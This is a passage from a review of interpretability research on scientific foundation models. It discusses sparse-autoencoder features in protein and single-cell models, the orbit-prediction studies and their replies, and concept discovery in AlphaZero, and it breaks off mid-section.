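Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and it promises a further publication in its account for customers. As far as is publicly known, neither company had published results from a larger cohort by early December 2026. GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites. The study could eventually provide such results. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a later conference paper on the model, mentions cell-free DNA but gives no Alzheimer's result.

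Goodfire has since described the finding more boldly. Its *Life Sciences* page calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, and describes it as validated on an independent cohort. The original account called the work "an early proof-of-concept", which fits the evidence better. Few outsiders have commented. Decoding Bio praised the work for turning a model's internals into testable hypotheses, but did not discuss the width of the intervals or the possible confounders.

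The OPTIMA result gives some independent support to the claim that fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's. That claim is close to confirmed, although it may not have been new. The claims that length beats methylation and that it reflects the biology of the disease are still hypotheses.

A cancer test based partly on fragment patterns has much more evidence behind it. *Early detection of multiple cancer types using multidimensional cell-free DNA fragmentomics* (2025) reports that, in an independent cohort of 677 people with cancer and 687 without, the test detected 87.4% of the cancers and correctly gave a negative result to 97.8% of the people without cancer.

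An Alzheimer's test would also compete with existing blood tests. According to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared four since May 2025, including ones that measure forms of the protein tau. GEN reports that adding protein markers raised Pleiades's success rate from 89% to 97%. A doctor who can already order a protein test would find it more useful to know how much adding fragment length improves that test.

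## Protein models and their unlabelled features

Goodfire could explain the nine features it found in Pleiades because all nine tracked fragment length, which is easy to measure. By contrast, most features in protein models do not match anything biologists have labelled. Some may mark parts of proteins whose role is still unknown, and others may be artifacts of the data or the SAE.

### What a protein model learns

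A protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids from the visible ones. At each hidden position, it assigns a probability to each of the twenty amino acids. Training reduces the sum of −ln p(xᵢ | visible amino acids) over the hidden positions, where xᵢ is the correct amino acid. A model that assigns all twenty the same probability scores −ln(1/20) ≈ 3.0 at each position, and one that assigns the correct amino acid a probability of 0.5 scores −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.7.

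Evolution provides many of the clues that protein models use to predict amino acids. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over time, because a bulkier one may fit only beside a smaller one. A model can therefore use either to predict the other without using any physics, even if they lie hundreds of positions apart in the chain. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, protein models group amino acids by their chemistry and can predict the effects of mutations, but they do not represent the forces that make a protein fold.

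A protein model might have learned patterns that databases lack, because databases grow slowly. To add a motif, biologists have to find protein regions that share a function and then align their sequences. By 2025 they had entered only about 350 short motifs in one leading database, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. But sequences can resemble each other just because the proteins share a recent ancestor, so a feature that fires consistently gives biologists a reason to look for a function but doesn't prove that there is one.

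### InterPLM

In *InterPLM* (2024), later published in *Nature Methods*, Simon and Zou trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, which the SAE expanded to 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of curator-reviewed protein annotations. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer matched a concept at that threshold, covering 15 concepts.

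Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence for superposition. However, the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so it has many more chances of a match. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons, a much smaller gap than the gap in raw counts.

The recall measure is also lenient. It counts a domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit) as found if the feature fires on any amino acid in it. One feature fires on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 1.0 by this measure and 0.011 by the ordinary one. The lenient measure is reasonable for a feature that marks a key spot, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature covers the whole domain.

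As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single kind of amino acid. The features for biological concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, but a feature that fires on every glycine could appear even in an untrained model.

The researchers also used steering to test whether ESM-2 uses its features. In collagen-like proteins, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features fire at the same interval. When the researchers strengthened one of these features at a single glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Strengthening features that fire on any glycine changed the prediction only at the steered position.

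#### A protein with a missing label

Feature f/939 activates on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in enzymes that break down certain molecules related to the building blocks of DNA and RNA. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Ordinary scoring would count the exception, protein B2GFH1, as a false positive.

Simon and Zou found that the sequence around the amino acid where f/939 fired closely resembled the labelled Nudix boxes, and that InterPro, another protein database, listed a Nudix motif for the protein. They concluded that Swiss-Prot's annotation was incomplete.

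They are probably right, but InterPro largely assigns motifs by matching sequences to known patterns, so its entry is not an experimental test of what B2GFH1 does. The feature showed that one database lacked a fact already recorded in another. Feature f/436 revealed a similar omission, that of a domain found in many enzymes that cut proteins.

A third feature, f/9046, fires in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot marks the places that bind a sugar compound and a magnesium ion, right next to the amino acids where the feature fires. Simon and Zou suggest that unlabelled enzymes bind the same molecules at the corresponding places. Neither database could settle this hypothesis, which Simon and Zou note needs further validation.

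In a follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) developed a way to judge which features are reliable enough for annotation. They compared features with more than 20 annotation sources, so a feature is less likely to look new only because one database has a gap.

### Features for a single protein family

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. InterPLM has examples of both among its features for beta barrels, which are barrel-shaped protein structures. One feature fires almost exclusively on one family of barrel-shaped receptors, with an F1 score of 0.998. Two related features also fire on other barrels.

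A feature that fires on only one protein family can help biologists recognise new members, but it reveals little about what any part of the protein does. The members share an ancestor as well as a function, so the feature could be responding to any sequence they inherited. A feature that fires on the same site in unrelated families is better evidence that the site has a function.

Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. The probes relied partly on sequence patterns that biologists already knew were important. Other features helped the prediction but had no known role, and the team hypothesized that these might reflect unknown mechanisms. They also provided a tool for viewing the features on protein structures.

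### ESMC and the atlas

In May 2026 Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation, released ESMC, a much larger protein model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. The version with 6 billion weights has 80 layers. *A world model of protein biology* (Biohub, 2026) describes the SAE used to interpret it, which has 16,384 features at layer 60, with 64 active at each amino acid. Biohub used these features to organise the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Users can search the atlas for proteins that share a feature even when their sequences are very different.

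Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives an example that could be useful for gene editing. The atlas groups TnpB proteins, which bacteria use to cut DNA at places specified by a piece of RNA, with Fanzor proteins, which do the same in eukaryotes, even though their sequences have little in common. This is a rediscovery, because biologists had already connected the two families and had shown in 2023 that Fanzor cuts DNA this way. Biohub also reports that the atlas reveals links missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes. Its announcement doesn't describe any experiment confirming a new function that a feature had suggested.

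The laboratory tests in the announcement were of binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. To design them, the team used ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC. They fixed the target, predicted how a candidate would attach to it, calculated which changes to the candidate's sequence would improve the prediction, and repeated the process. Across five targets important in cancer and immunology, 36–88% of the small binders and 15–29% of the antibody-like ones worked. These results are good evidence that ESMFold2's predictions hold for new proteins, but not evidence for what the SAE features mean, because the design method did not use those features.

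#### Predicting what enzymes do

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features help to identify enzymes. They trained a linear classifier to assign microbial enzymes to 161 classes of chemical reaction. Given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard program that copies the label of the most similar known protein. When they also gave the classifier each feature's level of activity, its accuracy rose to 85.6%.

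The features are most useful when BLASTp finds no match, as happened for 123 of the 974 test proteins. The feature classifier's top five predictions included the correct class for 62.1% of these. Hu and colleagues did not report the same test on ESMC's raw activations, so the comparison shows that ESMC contains useful information about enzymes, but not that the SAE made it easier to use.

Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins in the atlas that may be enzymes. They found these by searching existing domain annotations for keywords, not by looking at SAE features. Nobody has yet tested the proteins in the laboratory.

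### How many features match a label

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose chat model to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. The model reads each protein through ESMC and builds its own internal record of it while predicting the structure. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on these records and compared the features with Swiss-Prot. A feature got a label only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. 13.7% of the features met this standard, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

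This control compared a trained SAE with an untrained one, but RumiFold was fully trained in both cases. The result therefore shows that training the SAE matters, but not that the features depend on what RumiFold learned. Simon and Zou tested that more directly by shuffling the protein model's weights. The 1.1% is still useful as a rough error rate. If the trained SAE produces chance matches equally often, about one in twelve of its labels is a coincidence.

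An SAE trained on the ESMC activations that RumiFold receives had a larger share of labelled features (21.3%), but most of those detected protein families. RumiFold's features more often marked enzymes' active sites. Of 69 active-site concepts, 19 had their own feature in RumiFold and 7 had one in ESMC. Lu and colleagues did not ablate the features, so it is unclear whether RumiFold uses them.

#### A proposed enzyme

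Lu and colleagues also looked for new functions by erasing single amino acids from RumiFold's record of a protein and checking how its predictions changed. They tried this on TMEM68, a human enzyme kept out of most of RumiFold's training. Erasing one histidine lowered the model's probability that the protein is an enzyme from 0.85 to 0.65. Laboratory experiments published in 2023 had already shown that TMEM68 stops working without that histidine. Lu and colleagues do not call this a discovery, because a comparison with related enzymes would have pointed to the same amino acid. The method did not identify the known catalytic amino acids in four of twelve other case studies.

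In a written answer, RumiFold predicted that DORIP1, a protein that binds a dopamine receptor, may also cut other proteins, a previously unknown function. This answer depended mainly on one cysteine and, more weakly, on one histidine. The two are far apart in the sequence but close together in the predicted structure, as they would be in a real enzyme of this kind. However, a separate classifier in RumiFold gave the same function a low score. No one has reported a laboratory test, and the hypothesis came from editing the record rather than from an SAE feature.

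### Descriptions written by AI

ESMC's SAE features all have written descriptions, but only about a fifth of the features in the RumiFold team's separate SAE on ESMC passed the labelling rule. The two SAEs use different layers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but many of the descriptions probably include details that can't be confirmed with Swiss-Prot.

AI agents running on GPT-5 wrote the feature descriptions, according to Yoo's slides *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, which summarise Biohub's paper of the same name. For each feature, the agents look at the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate it most, propose a description, check it against proteins they have not seen, and revise it. Checking new proteins helps to remove descriptions that fit only the original examples. But the agents rely on Swiss-Prot's annotations, so they have the least information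 when a feature marks something new.

Simon and Zou had earlier tested such descriptions by having the language model Claude write them for 1,200 features and then use each one to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. Claude also saw annotations of the new proteins and had to predict only the feature's highest activity in each protein. A description that named the right protein family could therefore score well even if it was wrong about which part of the protein mattered.

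In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested 141 features from Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. For each feature, they showed a language model four stretches of protein where the feature fired and one where it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The language model was right at least half the time for 17 features. But a simple rule based only on which amino acids the feature had fired on did slightly better overall, and it met the same threshold for 16 of those 17 features. The language model may therefore have recognised little more than that the feature fired on the same amino acid each time, such as cysteine.

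The researchers then tested AI-written descriptions of the 17 features against Swiss-Prot. They split each description into a claim about the kind of amino acid and a claim about its setting, such as "cysteines that hold a zinc ion". The split matters because a feature that responds only to the kind of amino acid can seem to respond to the setting. Suppose a set of proteins has 10,000 amino acids, of which 200 are cysteines, and that 50 of the cysteines and no other amino acids hold zinc. Then 0.5% of all the amino acids hold zinc. If a feature fires on every cysteine, whether or not it holds zinc, 25% of the amino acids it fires on will hold zinc, which is 50 times the overall rate. But 25% is also the rate among cysteines, so the feature shows no enrichment when compared with cysteines alone.

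Tests confirmed all 17 claims about the kind of amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about the setting. Some of the other five may have failed because there was too little data. The successes included zinc features, which fired on zinc sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected among cysteines and histidines. A description can thus be right about the amino acid but wrong about the biology, which is the part that would interest someone looking for a new function.

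### Candidate changes to nanobodies

In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) used SAE features to suggest specific changes to proteins. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that are more useful as drugs if they tolerate heat. The team fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures, trained an SAE on the fine-tuned model, and used a linear probe to find the features that best predicted stability.

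Several of these features fired on amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, such as a cysteine that helps hold the structure together. Two others pointed to new candidates, methionine at position 41 and tyrosine at position 104. Several of the remaining top features were hard to interpret.

The team tested the candidates with computer simulations of the molecules. They placed each amino acid at the suggested position and at two nearby positions, and calculated the change in folding energy. A negative change means the protein becomes more stable.

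| Amino acid and position | Simulated energy change (kcal/mol) | Probe's predicted change in melting temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrosine, 102 | +2.11 | −0.75 |
| Tyrosine, 103 | +0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tyrosine, 104 | −1.65 | +0.58 |
| Methionine, 40 | −7.69 | +0.80 |
| Methionine, 41 | −8.89 | +1.11 |
| Methionine, 42 | −2.66 | +2.07 |

The simulation supports tyrosine at position 104, the only one of the three positions where tyrosine made the protein more stable. The case for methionine at position 41 is weaker, because methionine helped almost as much at position 40. The probe also predicted the largest gain at position 42, where the gain in the simulation was smallest.

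With three more mutations included, the probe and the simulation agreed on the direction of the change in eight of nine cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce agreement this high only about 2% of the time, but neighbouring positions in the same nanobody are not independent. The simulations also started from structures predicted by AlphaFold 3 rather than measured ones.

As with BPNet, the model could have scored every possible single change without anyone examining its internals. The features mainly help by revealing patterns shared by many nanobodies. Murakami and colleagues report no laboratory measurements of the altered nanobodies, so both candidates are still hypotheses. Making the two variants and measuring their melting temperatures would test them directly.

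## Accurate models of cells and orbits that missed the mechanism

The main difficulty with protein models is finding out what their features mean. Another difficulty is that a model can do its task well, and even have readable features, without having learned the mechanism scientists hoped to find in it. Researchers have reported this in models of gene activity in single cells and in a network that predicts planetary orbits. In both cases, some of the failure may be due to the test.

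### Geneformer and scGPT

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in one cell by counting the RNA copies of each gene. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on such measurements from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. They learn to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest.

Biologists want these models to contain the rules of gene regulation, meaning which transcription factors control which genes. But a model can make good predictions without those rules. Suppose transcription factor C switches on both gene A and gene B. A and B will then be active in the same cells, so a model can predict A from B without any information about C. This shared pattern, called co-expression, doesn't show that switching off C would silence both genes while switching off B would leave A unchanged.

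In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for regulation inside both models. He trained a separate SAE with 4,608 features on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, using 2,000 cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line. To label a feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they included more members of a known group, such as the genes for DNA repair, than expected by chance.

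Across Geneformer's layers, 82,525 features were active, and 52.4% of them matched at least one entry in five biological databases. In scGPT, 31.0% of the 24,527 active features matched. Kendiukhov treats the Geneformer total as the number of biological concepts that the model fits into 1,152 dimensions, but the total overstates that number. Each layer has its own 1,152 activations, and Kendiukhov chose to make each dictionary four times that size. The same pathway can also have features in several layers.

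Geneformer does seem to use at least some of these features. Kendiukhov switched off 50 of the well-labelled ones at layer 11, one at a time. In the median case, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that matched the feature's label as for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, possibly because Kendiukhov had to replace the cells' real activity levels with a constant.

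### The gene-knockdown test

To look for regulation, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment with CRISPR interference, a technique that turns a chosen gene down without cutting the DNA. The test had four steps:

1. Choose 100 genes that the experimenters had turned down. Of these, 48 make transcription factors whose known targets appear in a database called TRRUST.
2. For each gene, run 20 of the altered K562 cells through Geneformer and the layer-11 SAE.
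3. Find the features whose activity clearly differs from that in unaltered cells.
4. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than chance would explain.

Turning a gene down changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, which fell short of Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

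The SAE might have missed regulation because it was trained on only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best result, five of the 48 factors passed, up from three, but none of the original three were among them. This suggests that the factors passed by chance. If each factor was tested at the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 48 would be expected to pass by chance.

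Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the SAE. His earlier study of the models' attention weights, which control how much a model draws on one gene when processing another, supports this. It found that the weights reflected co-expression but nothing specific to regulation.

The knockdown test could still have missed some regulation that Geneformer had learned. Turning a gene down changed only 2.5 features on average, so step 4 had few genes to work with. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the true relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some of the listed ones may not operate in K562 cells. Applying step 4 to the raw gene measurements would be a useful control, because no model of these cells could pass the test if turning down a factor doesn't detectably change its listed targets in the cells themselves.

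### Predicting the experiments

Researchers can also test a model without an SAE, by having it predict what happens when a gene is altered. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) cite benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 that suggest single-cell foundation models do not consistently beat simpler methods at this.

The researchers also built an artificial system of 128 genes in which they knew every regulatory link. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells, attached a second network, and trained the pair on a million cells with altered genes. The combined model was good at distinguishing the effects of different alterations. But its typical error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicts the average altered cell. The baseline contains no information about regulation,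 since it makes the same prediction for every alteration. It probably does well because an average is rarely very wrong.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then compared the model's attribution scores with the true regulatory links, and repeated the comparison as if they knew only some of the links. Their conclusions depended strongly on which set of links they used. This is another reason to be cautious about the 6.2% figure, which relies on one incomplete database.

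### A network that predicts orbits

Gene regulation is a difficult test case because nobody knows all the correct answers. Planetary orbits are easier. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

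Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They proceeded as follows:

1. Simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and record the positions at regular intervals.
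2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. It had 109 million weights. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to choose the right bin.
3. Check the predictions on new solar systems. They were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.)
4. Train the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position, using a limited number of correct answers.
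5. Run a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predicted forces, given the two masses and the distance. Repeat this on five samples of solar systems.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that a network that already computes forces to predict motion should need only a few examples to start reporting them. The team calls its general method an "inductive bias probe", after a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns to others when data are scarce. It tests how the network learns a new task, rather than reading its activations as the probes described earlier do.

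The network's forces were poor, even for our own solar system, where the team had supplied 1% of the correct values. The symbolic regression produced these formulas:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

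Three of the five formulas do not contain r, so in them a planet's distance from its star has no effect on the force. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the five formulas should not be taken as five different laws in the network. But the procedure could find the right law when the predictions were good. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

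The team also trained a new network on systems of just two bodies with similar masses, where the force should be easier to learn. The regression then gave m₁ / e^r, which is still wrong.

A network can predict well in this way because training only requires it to learn what it needs for the next prediction. For example, in the same study, the team took a network that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the board. Its reconstruction was often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

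### A network with physics built in

A few years earlier, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network they had trained on 30 years of data about the movements of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design.

The network treated each body as a point with an unknown mass, and one part of it calculated the force between each pair. The design required each body's acceleration to equal the total force on it divided by its mass, and the forces between two bodies to be equal and opposite. Training therefore had to find only the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Symbolic regression on the part that calculated the force then gave the inverse-square law.

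This is a rediscovery, and the researchers supplied much of the physics themselves. Their design also made the network easy to interpret. They had decided in advance where in the network the force would be, so they didn't have to search thousands of activations for something that resembled one.

### Replies to the orbit study

In February 2026, two teams published replies to the orbit study. One team changed how the network was built and trained, and the other questioned the test.

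#### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so the lists don't initially show that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. A linear probe showed that the original network had only partly learned this order. The best match between its lists and the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters of points. A network without an accurate representation of distance will have difficulty calculating a force that depends on it.

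The team therefore trained a new network on ordinary coordinates. Small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this, and the network then predicted well, but it still did not represent forces precisely.

Next, the researchers limited how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws make two positions enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

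x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration. If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it will reach 14 in the next step unless a force acts on it. If it reaches only 13.5, the acceleration accounts for the missing 0.5. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

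| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks' internal variables thus resembled Newton's in one case and Kepler's in the other. Longer histories gave more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one that represents force less well.

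The two-position limit depends on a simplification, although Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal. Every star in their simulation has the same mass, so a planet's position determines its acceleration. If the masses varied, as they did in the original study, the network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls on its planet, because two show only where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The researchers also chose the limit because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they had to know about force to probe for it.

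#### Questioning the test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original network had learned more than the test revealed. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size, then trained a linear probe to predict the force from the network's activations, without changing its weights. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. For a linear probe on the raw positions, the correlation was only 0.45, so the network had evidently computed some of the information needed to predict the force. When the researchers further trained the whole network to output forces, as in the original test, the correlation was 0.05.

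They argue that the further training damaged what the network had learned. Every example in that training had a star of the same mass, and information about speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most. This criticism applies better to the test on our own solar system than to the table of wrong formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

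The two teams also measured different things. The original team tested whether the network would apply Newton's law to a new task, whereas a probe can read information that a network never uses. Symbolic regression on the probe's output did not recover the full law. It gave 1/r² plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass, while Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. The average error was about 25%. The network probably represented something close to the force, but there is no good evidence that it learned a universal law.

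Further training can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested models of exploding stars that predicted the explosions poorly. A linear probe found almost no information about the gas's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Training a whole model to output the energy raised the correlation to 0.71, but the gain came from the new training. Such tests should therefore include a probe on the unchanged model.

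### The argument for building explanations in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use both the cell models and the orbit study to argue that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". In their view, the main obstacle is that models often fail to learn real mechanisms, so better tools for reading them will not help. Ordinary training puts no pressure on a model to organise what it learns into explanations, and researchers can't extract explanations the model hasn't formed. They conclude that training itself has to encourage models to form them.

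In a well-known example from the philosophy of science, anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both predictions are equally good, but only the first also explains what it predicts. If a model is trained only to predict, nothing in its training teaches it to distinguish the two.

Posner and colleagues propose mechanistic world models, which are built from mechanisms. Each mechanism is written m = (V, f), where V is a set of things with properties and f is the process that changes them. For gravity, V could be the masses and positions of two bodies, and f the way each changes the other's motion. The model would use the same mechanism for every pair of bodies. The aim is to account for as many observations as possible with a small library of mechanisms, and to explain new observations by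 combining or refining existing ones. Lemos's network is a simple example, with one mechanism that people had largely specified.

Physicists have debated similar choices. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting it to scientific knowledge. Researchers can pursue either goal by designing the model for it or by analyzing the model after training. They stress that design has drawbacks, since a structure simple enough to understand may be unable to represent some patterns, and built-in knowledge may make a model less adaptable. The orbit networks illustrate the first drawback, because the one limited to two positions predicted less accurately.

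#### What interpretation can still do

Posner and colleagues are right that a faithful account of a model may be false of the world, but it is useful to discover when this happens. Geneformer's ability to predict gene activity gave little indication that it lacked regulatory rules. Posner and colleagues' evidence that single-cell models learn co-expression comes partly from a study of the models' internals. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues recommend using attribution to diagnose such problems. When their models sorted blood cells into subtypes, the attribution scores agreed better with known marker genes for cells the models classified correctly than for those they misclassified.

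Such a diagnosis can also help researchers train a better model. Liu and colleagues used a probe to find the problem with the bins, then redesigned the network. Researchers can therefore combine interpretation after training with structure built in beforehand.

Explanatory structure can sometimes be extracted from a model after ordinary training. BPNet's designers did not build in how transcription factors affect one another, yet Avsec and colleagues extracted from it the one-way effect of Sox2 on Nanog, which genome editing confirmed at one site. The failures with cells and orbits show only that ordinary training does not always teach a model the mechanism.

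A model that lacks the mechanism can also suggest a true hypothesis. Kepler's ellipses contained no force, but Newton's theory built on them. If an astronomer in 1600 could have read the network that was given 100 positions, they could have found the ellipse, which would have been a major discovery. Co-expression can be useful in a similar way. If a gene of unknown function appears in a Geneformer feature alongside many DNA-repair genes, it might also help repair DNA, and a laboratory could test this without assuming anything about Geneformer. But biologists can already look for co-expression directly in the measurements, so the model would be worth using only if its suggestions were right more often than the ones they get that way. Kendiukhov did not test this.

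#### Choosing what to build in

Building structure into a model requires knowing which structure is right. For orbits, researchers could use three centuries of physics, but nobody has an equally complete theory of the cell. An assumption that works for planets may also be false for genes. Lemos's network, for example, was built on the assumption that forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, but a transcription factor can switch on a gene without the gene affecting it in return.

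Researchers could try several structures and keep the one that predicts best, but in the orbit experiments this would have favoured the ellipses. A better test would use situations where the two explanations predict different motion. If a passing star pulled a planet off course, a network that continued the old ellipse would fail, while one that calculated forces might succeed if it could take the new star into account. Liu's team speculates that models based on forces will work better in unfamiliar situations.

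In biology, experiments that alter genes serve the same purpose. Kendiukhov recommends including their data in the original training of single-cell models, so that a model can't do well by learning co-expression alone. This may not be enough, since the simulated version of scGPT was worse overall than a simple average even after further training on a million altered cells. However, its original training did not include those cells, so the result is not a direct test of Kendiukhov's proposal.

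## Chess concepts and a theorem about knots

Chess positions and knots are easier to study than cells because a computer can produce as many examples as researchers want, without measurement error. People can also check what a network seems to have learned by solving new problems or writing a proof. In two projects at Google DeepMind and its predecessor DeepMind, people learned something from a trained network and checked it in one of these ways.

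### What AlphaZero knows about chess

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

An early study of AlphaZero's internals, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), found that its activations corresponded closely to many concepts that chess players already used. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Tom McGrath, now at Goodfire, worked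 on both studies.

Another network provides some evidence that such concepts exist. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may represent familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read.

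### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z. They had no labelled examples, so they used AlphaZero's search to find the weights:

1. Go through AlphaZero's games and keep the positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. Choosing well in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
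2. From each position, take the line of play that the search judged best and several lines it judged clearly worse.
3. Look for weights that give the best line a higher score than the worse lines at every step. If the purpose of the plan is to prevent something, look for a lower score instead.
4. Of all the lists that pass, choose the one with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, which sets most of the weights to zero.

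Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (3, 1, 2) in the best line and (1, 0, 2) in a worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, and the weights (0, 1, 0) give 1 and 0, so both lists of weights score the best line higher and pass. At the next step, the activations are (4, 1, 0) in the best line and (2, 3, 0) in the worse one. The first list still passes, with scores of 4 and 2, but the second fails, with 1 and 3. Each extra comparison rules out more lists.

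One of the layers the team searched has 16,384 neurons, so many lists can pass a limited number of comparisons by chance. The team used two filters to remove results that applied to only one position or represented ideas that players already knew.

#### Teachable to a weaker network

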